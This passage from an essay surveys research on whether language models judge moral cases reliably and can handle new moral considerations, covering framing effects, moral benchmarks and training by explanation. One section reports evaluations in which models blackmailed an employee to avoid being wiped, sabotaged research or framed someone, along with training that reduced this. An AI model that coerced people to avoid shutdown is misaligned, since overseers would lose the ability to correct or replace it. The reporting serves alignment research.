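Sparse autoencoder features, another kind of component, did follow the cue word. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal state into many simpler patterns, called features. The features that had looked moral responded to a phrase about a good harvest 70–99% as strongly as to a moral phrase when both ended in "is morally". Without "morally", they barely responded even to moral phrases. A researcher who compared moral prompts ending in "morally" with neutral prompts that lacked it would have mistaken these word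 detectors for moral understanding.

#### Is there a distinctly moral category?

These results refute only one version of the claim that networks learn a distinctly moral category. The models could still identify which standard applied. When completing "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' chosen standard in 81–92% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states also picked out the moral phrase in 90% of cases where the phrases differed only in who would suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt versus your own.

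This information had little influence on the verdicts, however. When Liga and colleagues removed it from the internal states of eight of the smaller models, the preference for the better version of a moral pair weakened by only 2–11% in seven of them. The models thus had a moral category but relied mostly on general mechanisms for telling good from bad.

The finding also casts doubt on some earlier evidence. The moral direction in BERT came from verbs chosen to span good and bad, so it may represent good and bad in general. The test that found moral content early in OLMo-2's training compared moral text with neutral text, so it can't distinguish morality from other kinds of evaluation.

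A classifier could still follow what matters morally without a special moral faculty, as people may do if Railton is right. General machinery might even help with new considerations, since a network that detects when things go badly for someone could detect a harm that no moral label had covered. But the same network might also rate an action as worse because of bad luck or bad manners, so a developer who wants to block only serious wrongs would need another way to distinguish them.

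The experiments were also limited to short English phrases and models far smaller than the best ones of 2026. When the models had to choose between two options labelled A and B, the ten heads mattered more than every random set of heads in fewer than half of the models.

### Are people any steadier?

Defenders can reply that wording sways people too. In the best-known evidence, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a safe and a risky response to a threat to many lives. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 28% chose the risky one, and when they were described in terms of deaths, 78% did. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently had they read the other wording. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) reports a similar test on GPT-3,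 which chose the risky option 45% of the time with the first wording and 74% with the second, a smaller shift than in people.

That comparison favours the models more than most would, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problem to expose the effect of wording. Wording often influences people less. Euphemisms, for example, lowered their ratings of misconduct by about half a point out of five. The Reddit study doesn't settle whether people or models are steadier, because it compared the models' new verdicts with their earlier ones and not with people's. In Schröder's experiment, where people and models judged the same edits, people responded much more strongly to the changes in meaning than the models did.

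How much it helps to reply that people are inconsistent too also depends on the classifier's purpose. A classifier that only has to predict people's verdicts should reproduce their inconsistencies. If it is meant to follow what matters morally, human inconsistency shows only that the labels are flawed as well.

#### When a rewording changes the facts

A stronger reply is that some of these edits change more than the wording. *Fragility* itself warns that a new point of view can alter how deliberate an action seems or how close the people are. A first-person account also comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, so a sensible judge may discount parts of it that she would accept from a neutral narrator. Some of the persuasive sentences add evidence, such as the narrator's admission that they have reacted this way before. Deleting a sentence can also remove relevant facts, as when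 one edit cut the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models prefer doing nothing, has the same problem. In one of its 218 dilemmas, a friend is ready to kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. One version asks whether you would tell the friend to go ahead, and the other asks whether you would stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as a bias, and they cite earlier work that found it to be stronger in models than in people. But someone who thinks we are more responsible for what we do than for what we allow could answer "no" twice without contradicting herself.

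*A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models reproduced a human framing effect. People more readily accept sacrificing one person to save several when the act is impersonal, such as diverting a trolley, than when they must push someone to his death. Many philosophers would say that these acts differ morally, so the effect may reflect the content of the actions rather than their wording.

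This reply explains a good part of the 24.3% for changes in point of view, though nobody has measured how much. It doesn't explain the effects of option labels, the placement of instructions or a remark about the weather, because none of these changes what the narrator did.

#### Larger and newer models

The dilemmas about inaction are also the clearest evidence that larger models are more consistent. A model is consistent if its verdicts favor the same outcome in both versions of a dilemma, whether that is the deer's quick death or its survival.

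| Model family | Consistent answers, smaller model (%) | Consistent answers, larger model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (12B, 27B) | 44.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B, 70B) | 45.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B, 27B) | 64.2 | 82.1 |

These rates are lower than the models would achieve on ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. Shaw and colleagues also found that distractors affected GPT-4.1 less than their small models, but within model families they found only a weak trend with size, with some exceptions. On a sample of the Reddit posts, four models that reason before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers rearranged the prompt.

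None of these experiments measured how steady the strongest models of late 2026 are. Indirect evidence suggests that newer models respond well to small changes in meaning. Liga and colleagues wanted language models to check their additional pairs, so they first tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 242 pairs that people had rated. The models had to say which version was better and what kind of standard was involved, and all three agreed with the human annotators well enough to pass. But the models saw both versions side by side, which makes the crucial difference much easier to notice than when a classifier receives one description at a time.

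Steadier verdicts in newer models would not by themselves show that the verdicts follow moral content, because a model can also become steadier by responding less to changes in meaning. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of Schröder's original and edited scenarios correlated at 0.99, even though the edits changed the meaning as well as the wording.

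## Can models find what matters when the description does not point to it?

Most of these experiments used short descriptions, whose writers had already picked out what matters morally. When a model misjudged the case of the elder's beard, for example, the description had mentioned both the beard and the motive.

In a case written in the usual style, a volunteer sees signs that a couple are neglecting their three children, and his boss tells him to keep quiet. Should he report it?

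Kilov and colleagues tell the same story differently. Ethan volunteers at a cat rescue and visits a home to see whether it would suit a cat. It is a warm day after some rain. A man at the home wears a wrinkled shirt, and a woman wears a ragged sweater. Three thin children in threadbare clothes come up and try to hug Ethan. Boxes and bags cover the floors, a train goes by and dogs bark. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw. She tells him not to tell anyone else. What, if anything, should he do now?

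This version never uses the word "neglect", and the visit is about a cat. A reader has to notice the children, connect how thin they are with how they behave towards a stranger, and consider that the family may simply be poor. The short version leaves none of this to the reader, and its conclusion may be wrong, since worn clothes are not neglect.

Kilov and colleagues list five ways in which an ordinary test case points to what matters. Its writer keeps only details with an obvious moral meaning, describes them with words like "steal" or "save", frames the case as a dilemma, and cuts irrelevant details that might distract. The fifth is harder to avoid. Readers assume that a storyteller mentions things for a reason, so whatever is left looks important. Even the group's own noisy cases have this problem. In one, a grandmother serves a man grilled octopus a week after he finished a book on how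 intelligent octopuses are. The question doesn't mention eating animals, but including the book strongly suggests that this is the issue.

Snoswell and colleagues compare testing models on ready-made cases to doing 99% of the work for them and grading the last 1%. The figure is rhetorical, but experiments can measure how much worse models do when they have to do more of the work themselves.

### Ready-made cases and noisy ones

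Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five abilities: finding the morally relevant features of a case, judging how much each one matters, saying why it matters, drawing a conclusion from these reasons, and noticing what further information would help. Six language models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 cases from published collections, covering all five abilities. The researchers picked the best human answer to each case. Then 590 online raters compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each ability.

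A standard method for such contests, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every contestant a strength *β* such that

probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^(−(*β*_A − *β*_B))).

The public's answers have a strength of 0 by definition. GPT-4o's strength for finding relevant features was 0.33, which means raters would prefer its answer to the public's 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories, including Ethan's, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details added. Another 22 members of the public and a group of professional moral philosophers answered. The experiment used the answers from nine of the philosophers. The table shows the percentage of contests each competitor would win against the public at finding relevant features, calculated from their strengths.

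| Who answered | Ready-made cases | Noisy cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56 | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Philosophers | not included | no clear difference |

On ready-made cases, no model did clearly worse than the public on any of the five abilities. On noisy cases, three models did worse at finding the relevant features, and two of these, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at judging their importance. No model differed clearly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at identifying what further information would help. The models therefore seem to have more trouble identifying what matters than reasoning about it. The philosophers did no better than the public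 on any of the five abilities, which surprised the researchers.

These gaps are fairly small. Even Claude's answers would win two in five comparisons with human answers. Raters of the noisy cases sided with the majority 73% of the time on average, but groups of eight people tossing coins would reach about 64%. The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers but used each model's first.

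That advantage was present in both experiments, so it can't explain why the models did worse in the second, but other differences might. The stories, human answers and raters all differed, and the raters were mostly North American in the first experiment and mostly British in the second. The ready-made cases were also public, so the models may have been trained on them. Some of the apparent effect of noise could therefore be due to unfamiliar cases.

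The version published in July 2026 has the same findings but adds that GPT-4o rewrote the stories for the noisy experiment. GPT-4o was also one of the three models that did not score below the public on the test. It may have found the relevant details more easily because it had written the text.

### The same cases with and without noise

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment, adding noise to cases and changing nothing else. They came to a much more optimistic conclusion.

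MORPH-1K is a collection of 1,000 cases selected from thousands that GPT-5.4 wrote. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first as written and then with an emotional anecdote, a lot of irrelevant detail or an unrelated chat added. A program converted the lists into embeddings and measured how similar they were, so nobody had to judge whether a list was good. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed similar for all eight models.

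Lazar, who worked on both studies, writes that moral sensitivity in written cases now "basically seems solved". He acknowledges that the test may be too easy, though a model with only half a billion parameters did poorly on it.

I think the new result answers a different question from the old one. A list can be stable without being right, since a model that overlooked Ethan's three children in both versions would get a high score. For evidence that the lists are right, the researchers rely on earlier findings that models do well on clean cases. They also favoured cases whose words scored highest in a dictionary of moral associations. The irrelevant details diluted these words without removing them, whereas the 2025 stories no longer contained such words. So MORPH-1K shows that models can ignore what doesn't matter when the text still marks what does. It is less certain whether they notice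 what matters when no word marks it, although the models of 2026 are much stronger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and may well do better at that too.

### Grading the reasoning

A model could notice the children and still reason badly about them. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tries to grade the reasoning itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each and 23,018 in all. Some criteria concern whether an answer identifies a particular consideration. Others concern whether it explains how two considerations bear on each other or suggests a workable next step. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, with negative weights for things that a good answer avoids. A language model checks each answer against the criteria one by one. Scores range from 0, for an answer that meets all the negative criteria and none of the positive ones, to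 100, for the reverse.

The researchers mainly graded thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. On average across 14 models, the traces met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those about weighing them logically. (The paper's text gives lower averages than its table for the first and last of these.) Bigger models did not reliably do better, and skill at mathematics or coding did not predict the scores.

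Models may consider things that their reasoning traces omit, because companies often publish only a summary of a model's thinking. The traces therefore can't establish that models miss half of what matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces satisfied 32% of the criteria for identifying considerations, the lowest figure of all. When Zhu and Lazar (2026) graded final answers instead, in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Gemini ranked first of 13 models with an overall score of 75.

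To check their criteria, Chiu and colleagues had experts write essays of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. Essays meant to be high quality averaged 53, and a second high-quality set arguing for the opposite conclusions averaged 55. The models' final answers scored between 63 and 75 on the larger set of dilemmas. A score of 70 therefore clearly doesn't indicate incompetence. But the models' higher scores don't show that they are better moral reasoners than the experts, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion.

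Zhu and Lazar had models write the criteria, as the experts had done. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered 84–89% of the experts' criteria. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were more specific than MoReBench's instructions allowed. After two language models rewrote these criteria in more general terms, the average score for final answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

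That rise could mean that the old criteria were unfair or that the new ones are too easy. I suspect the latter because small models also scored well. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, covered 81% of the experts' points. On the rewritten criteria, the similarly small Gemma 3 4B scored 89, one point below Claude Opus 4.6. A model can satisfy a general criterion with general advice. For example, it could soundly advise Ethan to "consider everyone affected" without having identified the children. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on their task and still fail in messier settings, where it has to work out for itself what matters.

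### The facsimile problem

Readers' approval is even weaker evidence, because good advice and a good imitation of it can look identical. Scientific American reported a study in which 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.

A model may imitate moral reasoning without the understanding that such reasoning normally indicates. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem in their *Nature* roadmap, which distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Stanford's *Moral evaluations*, material from a class on the paper, includes a photograph of Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic about a century ago. Hans tapped out correct answers with his hoof by responding to small movements his questioners made unknowingly, and he failed when the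 questioner didn't know the answer.

To detect a model that only imitates moral understanding, Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, which use situations where imitation and understanding should lead to different answers. They would combine these with confirmatory tests, which look for positive signs of competence. Famous dilemmas are useless as adversarial tests because they already appear in training data. The paper's example of an unfamiliar case involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the magazine of the university where one of the paper's authors teaches.

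Suppose a man donates sperm so that his infertile father and his stepmother can have a baby. He is then the baby's genetic father and, within the family, its half-brother. A model that relies on resemblance may rate this as wrong because the description shares so many words with descriptions of incest. But nobody has sex with a relative, and the baby's genetic parents aren't related by blood. A model that responds to the reasons against incest should treat the main ones as not applying here, and might instead flag the question of what the family will tell the child. Very little has been written about this arrangement, so a sensible answer is better evidence that a model responds to reasons than a sensible answer to the widely discussed trolley problem.

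#### Many considerations, and many moralities

The other two difficulties in the roadmap concern morality more than machines. One is that many considerations can bear on a single case, and which ones count depends on the context. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap therefore calls for test questions with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not.

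Ethan's case shows how demanding this could be. If we vary three details that matter (whether the children are thin, whether a social worker already visits, whether the boss has promised to report the matter herself) and three that don't (the weather, the train, Ethan's height), with two settings for each, we get 2^6 = 64 versions of the story. The details that matter divide these into eight groups of eight, and the verdict should be the same throughout a group, though it may differ between groups. Memorising one version would help a model little with the other 63, and a model that always outputs "report it" will be wrong wherever somebody else is already dealing with the problem.

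Moral pluralism is the last difficulty. People in different cultures and professions judge some cases differently, so a single answer key isn't enough to test a model used worldwide. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. MoReBench takes a different approach on a small scale, with 150 dilemmas in which models have to reason within a named moral theory. The models satisfied about 65% of the criteria for utilitarianism and Kantian ethics but 57% for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. The difference may simply reflect how much people have written about each theory.

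In most cases, Snoswell and colleagues would judge whether a model is reasonable instead of comparing its verdicts with an answer key. They call a model reasonable if its verdicts stay within the range that reasonable people accept, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. This standard suits contested cases well but is less helpful when a consideration is new, because people who have not yet thought about it have no settled range of reasonable views.

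### If a model passed

A sceptic might still call a model's performance a facsimile of moral competence even if it handled all 64 versions of Ethan's visit and did as well on fifty equally unfamiliar stories. One participant in the Stanford class asked whether we could prove that humans are morally competent by the same standard. The question is fair, because we decide whether a colleague has good judgement by watching what she does in varied situations and listening to her reasons, and we never check how her brain produces them.

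I think this reply is nearly right for anyone deciding whether to rely on a moral classifier. Calling a model a facsimile is useful if it helps us predict a case the model will get wrong. If a serious search finds no such case, the objection is only about the meaning of "understanding" and doesn't make the verdicts less reliable. Failures can also be misleading. RIET Lab tested twelve leading models on applying a moral principle to a case, and traced a large share of their low marks to the output format and the framing of the task.

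The tests described so far all ask the model a moral question, which tells it that there is something moral to find. Snoswell and colleagues want to remove this clue by giving models the raw records of software agents at work, without singling out the moment when something important happens. Lazar suggests starting from records in which people already know that something morally relevant happened, and checking whether a model that monitors them on its own identifies it. For Ethan, this would mean giving the model his notes on thirty home visits, asking which homes would suit a cat, and seeing whether it mentions the children.

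A model also has to detect when it has too little information. Ethan might ask whether a school or doctor already knows the family. Only 3 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested anything like this, mostly because a test with one question and one answer does not allow follow-up questions.

Lazar's group tested whether models choose coherently across cases. They took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, with increasing amounts of whatever made the statement worth choosing (for example, saving one life, then five, then fifty). Models then chose repeatedly between each version and an unrelated alternative. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as that amount increases. The best models scored 70–80%, and a base model, which has had pretraining but no further shaping, scored 10%. Coherence was worse on subjects further from what developers cover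 when they train models to behave well. Lazar has not yet tested why, but the pattern is worrying because new considerations are by definition far from that training. A model with inconsistent preferences there could pass a test on one unfamiliar case and contradict itself on the next.

### A test for a new consideration

A decisive test would have to control both what the model has learned and what it reads in the question. The DNA results posted online would make a good subject.

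1. Choose a consideration that nearly everybody accepts once someone points it out, here that a person's DNA also reveals facts about relatives. If people stayed divided, as Anna and Ben did over Schiavo, no verdict would count as a success.
2. Remove every discussion of it from the pretraining text as well as from the labels. Leave in the facts that it depends on, such as that brothers share genes and that people mind when others reveal their secrets.
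3. Write stories in which the consideration matters but nothing points to it. The man might post his results halfway through a long account of his interest in family history.
4. Turn each story into a contrast pair. The brother is a biological brother in one version and adopted in the other, where the results reveal nothing about him. Add control pairs that change only his job or his age.
5. Train a second model in exactly the same way, but with the removed text put back, and give it the same stories.

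If the first model rates the posting as worse when the brother is biological, and his job does not affect its rating, it has found a consideration that was in neither its labels nor its training text. If only the second model does this, the ability depended on people having already discussed the matter. If neither does, the stories are too hard or the models too weak, and the test gives no evidence about new considerations.

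The researchers could extend the test to measure how far the models can generalise. They could remove discussions of DNA from the training data first, then of family secrets, then of privacy altogether, training a new model each time and recording the stage at which the models stopped responding to the brother's adoption. This would address the objection that a success merely recombines old concerns about privacy, because no one would have to decide where recombination ends and real novelty begins.

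Nobody seems to have run such a test. The noisy stories of 2025 were new to the models, but their subjects, such as neglected children and clever octopuses, were familiar. MORPH-1K builds every case from five established kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), so it excludes new considerations by design. The sperm donation case combines familiar worries in a strange way. MoralExceptQA, a collection of cases about when it is all right to break a rule, at least requires a model to look past the rule's wording. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by Lazar's MINT Lab, reports that earlier models relied heavily on the literal rule and on associations between words, and that GPT-4 did much better with help from theories in moral psychology. But the purposes behind the rules in MoralExceptQA are familiar.

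The main obstacle is cost. Researchers can delete labels in an afternoon, but to delete a consideration from the pretraining data, they have to find every passage that hints at it without naming it, then train a model from scratch. They could afford to do this with a small model, but a small model might fail simply because it understands too little about heredity and brothers. In that case, an otherwise identical model trained on the full text would probably fail too.

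## Does learning reasons carry further than learning verdicts?

Anna and Ben gave identical labels to the pictures of ancient Greeks, so a classifier trained on those labels had no basis for choosing between Anna's verdict and Ben's on Terri Schiavo. Suppose they had also written down their reasons. Anna writes that a man is dead because he no longer breathes, and Ben writes that he is dead because he will never be aware of anything again. These reasons imply different verdicts on Schiavo, who went on breathing, even though neither Anna nor Ben has heard of her.

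Defenders of learned moral evaluation can therefore accept that labels alone don't settle how to judge new cases, and propose teaching a network which actions people find alike, or explaining each verdict to it. AI companies have begun to rely on explanation. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that Anthropic released an updated "constitution" for its model Claude in January 2026. The constitution sets out values that Claude should reason from in situations nobody anticipated, and the company is betting that this will be safer than guardrails alone.

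An explanation might teach more than a label because it can rule out more possible rules. In the earlier example, three facts about an action, including whether the owner agreed, gave eight kinds of action and 256 possible rules. A label on one kind of action leaves 128 rules. The explanation "wrong, because the owner did not agree, and that is enough by itself" settles all four kinds in which the owner did not agree, which leaves 2^4 = 16 rules.

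Explanations can still generalise in the wrong direction. Someone might say that reading a flatmate's diary is wrong because the diary is hers, or because it reveals things about her that she has not chosen to share. Both reasons fit the diary, but the first implies that the man who posts his own DNA results does nothing wrong, since the results are his. The second implies that he may be wronging his brother, which a learner could work out if it knew that brothers share genes. So a well-chosen reason, if stated broadly enough, can turn what would have been a new consideration into a recombination of familiar ones.

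### Which actions are alike

A robot penalised for stealing sweets should expect a penalty for stealing a purse without having to try it, but it can do so only if it treats the two acts as similar. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether learners generalise better when their judgements of similarity are closer to people's, a closeness they call representational alignment.

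In the simplest version of their theory, a learner knows people's ratings of two old actions, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and has to predict the rating of a new one. If the new action is equally similar to both, the prediction is

*ŷ* = *s*_new × (*y*₁ + *y*₂)/(1 + *s*_old),

where *s*_new is the similarity between the new action and each old one, and *s*_old is the similarity between the two old ones. Suppose people rate both old actions 40 points below neutral, and the true similarities are *s*_new = 0.6 and *s*_old = 0.5. The prediction is 0.6 × (−80)/1.5 = −32. A learner that sees hardly any connection between old and new, with *s*_new = 0.1, predicts about −5 and would treat the new action as nearly harmless. A mistake about how similar the old actions are to each other matters less. With *s*_old = 0.2, the prediction is −40.

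The researchers rewrote 50 statements from the justice part of ETHICS as actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 to 100, and another 200 judged how similar pairs of actions were. Twenty language models also scored the pairs for similarity. The correlation between a model's scores and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the closest model was far from matching people's judgments.

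Each model's scores then went to a simple learner that had no other information about the actions. It trained on half of the actions, making 1,000 choices from ten options at a time and receiving roughly the human rating of each chosen action as feedback. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

On the unseen half, learners with more human-like similarities made better choices. The correlation between representational alignment and the average rating of the chosen actions was 0.63, and it rose to 0.77 when the researchers counted only similarities between practised and unseen actions, as the theory predicts. A learner that used people's similarity judgements made about 18 bad choices (actions rated below 50) in 1,000, compared with 438 for a learner that treated actions as similar when their descriptions were equally long.

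Wynn and colleagues also blended each model's similarities with people's, and the learners improved as the human share increased. This is fairly good evidence that the similarities themselves were responsible. A correlation alone could not rule out that more human-like models are simply better models overall.

It is less clear what the similarities contained. Nobody told the people judging similarity to ignore morality, so they may have rated two actions as alike partly because both struck them as outrageous. In that case the learner received hints about the verdicts on the unseen half. The results for other qualities fit this suspicion. Human-like similarities also helped learners predict which actions people find loyal or compassionate, which tend to go with approval, but not how difficult an action is. (The researchers' explanation is that difficulty varies too much from one person to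 another.)

The unseen actions were also much like the practised ones, since both halves contain many unreasonable demands and petty refusals. When nine chat models made the choices directly, most averaged less than one bad choice, and representational alignment made little difference to their results. A harder test would include an action whose similarity to the old ones is easy to miss. For example, people who haven't considered that DNA results also reveal information about relatives would probably judge posting their own to be like posting holiday photographs, and a learner that copied their similarity judgements would make the same mistake.

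### The same act in different circumstances

People condemn one theft and excuse another, and similarity between actions doesn't explain why. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) presents COMETH, a system that learns which circumstances go with which verdicts on the same act. Like the hybrid version of Delphi, COMETH starts from Bernard Gert's moral rules. It uses the rules against killing, deceiving and breaking the law.

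The researchers chose six actions that each break one of these rules: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and joining an illegal protest. They wrote 50 scenarios for each action with help from GPT-4. They divided 101 participants into six groups, and each group judged 50 of the 300 scenarios. Each scenario therefore received about 17 verdicts of "blame", "neutral" or "support". The system processes them in four steps.

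1. A language model reduces each scenario to its core action, and a program groups scenarios that share one.
2. Within each action, the system sorts scenarios into contexts according to how people's verdicts were divided.
3. The language model lists circumstances that the scenarios in a context have in common, avoiding moral terms, and checks every scenario for each of them.
4. The system learns how strongly each circumstance points to each context. It then assigns a scenario to a context from its circumstances alone, and predicts that context's most common verdict.

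In the second step, COMETH measures how far a scenario's verdicts *p* are from a context's average verdicts *q*. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the three possible verdicts, which is 0 when the two match. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. About 18% of people blamed him, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. The closest context had averages of 8%, 33% and 59%. The divergence was about 0.06, below the limit of 0.12, so the scenario joined that context. If no context had been close enough, the system would have started a new one.

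COMETH's predictions matched the majority's verdict in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about a third for guessing. Morlat and colleagues say this is double the 30% the same language models achieve when asked directly for a verdict. However, the direct results in the paper's appendix average about 44%, so the gain looks closer to 15 points. Some of these direct results are also hard to interpret. For example, the appendix lists 100% agreement on euthanasia for a Llama model on a prompt it never answered in the required form.

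Agreement varied widely between actions. It was between 82% and 94% for killing to protect but between 22% and 38% for lying out of self-interest. The largest of the three language models judged this kind of lying better without COMETH.

Anyone can inspect the circumstances behind COMETH's predictions, and the farmer's case shows why this is useful. COMETH recorded an armed attacker, a rural barn and the late hour. The scenario mentions no weapon, so the language model must have added it, and the weapon is the detail that would matter most. The barn is hardly a reason to shoot someone. A circumstance can predict people's verdicts without being the reason for them, so learning such circumstances is not the same as learning reasons.

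The researchers tested COMETH on scenarios it had not learned from, holding out two of an action's 50 at a time, but all of them involved the same six actions. The design would not allow a test on a seventh, such as boiling crabs, because COMETH has no contexts for an action until people have judged some examples of it. The 60% therefore measures how well COMETH handles new circumstances for six familiar actions.

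### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic's researchers tested explanations more directly, and measured what a model does instead of what it says about an action. In 2025 the company had reported that leading models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model pursuing a goal reads emails showing that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can blackmail him or let him wipe it. Other dilemmas let the model sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three.

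Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly blame a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in these dilemmas the model reads emails and acts on its own. They think the model treated the unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in the sabotage dilemma when the AI had a name other than Claude.

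To reduce misconduct, the researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong. Training on these lowered misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then had the model answer such dilemmas with extra instructions, for example to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training on the answers. The model did nothing wrong in these transcripts either, but it discussed its ethical reasons more, and training on them lowered misconduct to about 3%.

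The most efficient training data looked much less like the test. In it, a user faced the dilemma of whether to achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude only gave advice. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Millions of tokens | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the right action | 30 | 15 |
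| Dilemmas like the test, with the right action and ethical reasoning | 29 | about 3 |
| More of the same | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1 |

After the advice training, a model facing Kyle's emails considered five options. It rejected blackmail because that would mean using private information to coerce someone, and it chose to comply because the company had approved the wipe through a legitimate process.

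#### Reasons or better answers?

These results fit the claim that reasons carry further than verdicts, but another of the paper's experiments complicates it. Claude produced the advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The first drafts were also advice about ethical dilemmas and presumably gave reasons, so giving reasons was not enough. The rewritten answers may have worked better because their reasons were better or because the advice itself was. Training a model on the rewritten advice without the explanations would help to separate these possibilities.

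Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution without examples of Claude answering a user. They generated documents discussing it in the style of ordinary pretraining text, and stories about AIs that behave admirably. A base model trained on these and then on ordinary chats blackmailed in 19% of cases, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. These rates cover only blackmail and come from a different starting model, so they aren't comparable with the 1% for advice. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Many described difficult conversations and narrated the AI's thinking to show why it acted as it did.

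#### What reached the separate audits

A low misconduct score on a test is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the model was trained on near-copies of that test. Anthropic therefore ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated misconduct on the test but did not reduce it on the audit. The model trained on advice did best overall of those compared. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and then on good chat examples improved every measure on a lighter version of the audit, and the improvement lasted through a later stage of training by reward.

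The company's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

The audits show that some training improves behavior in situations unlike the training examples. For a moral classifier, though, it matters what was new about those situations. The blackmail dilemma gives the model a new role and new powers, but the considerations are coercion, privacy and respect for legitimate oversight. Concerns like these came up often in the constitution and the advice, and some of the users who asked for advice were tempted to evade oversight themselves. Recombining familiar considerations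 in this way is impressive, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a consideration missing from the constitution, the advice and the pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful conduct in scenarios their evaluations don't cover.

Seven months later, another researcher at Anthropic was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training generalize further than others, while Lindsey describes the problems that remained after Anthropic had used the better methods on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards. *Teaching Claude Why* contains a small example of these narrow effects.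 Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

### Thinking before the verdict

A model may have learned good reasons but not use them when it answers immediately. If so, letting it think first should change its verdicts, especially on hard cases. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested this on 100 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged every scenario three times with thinking mode off (or, for Gemini, at the minimum) and three times with it on. The weights were the same in both modes, so any difference comes from the thinking or from chance.

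| Model | Verdicts that changed (%) | Stated moral theory changed (%) | Average thinking per answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 9 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 10 | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 11 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 19 | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9 | 15 | 2,639 |

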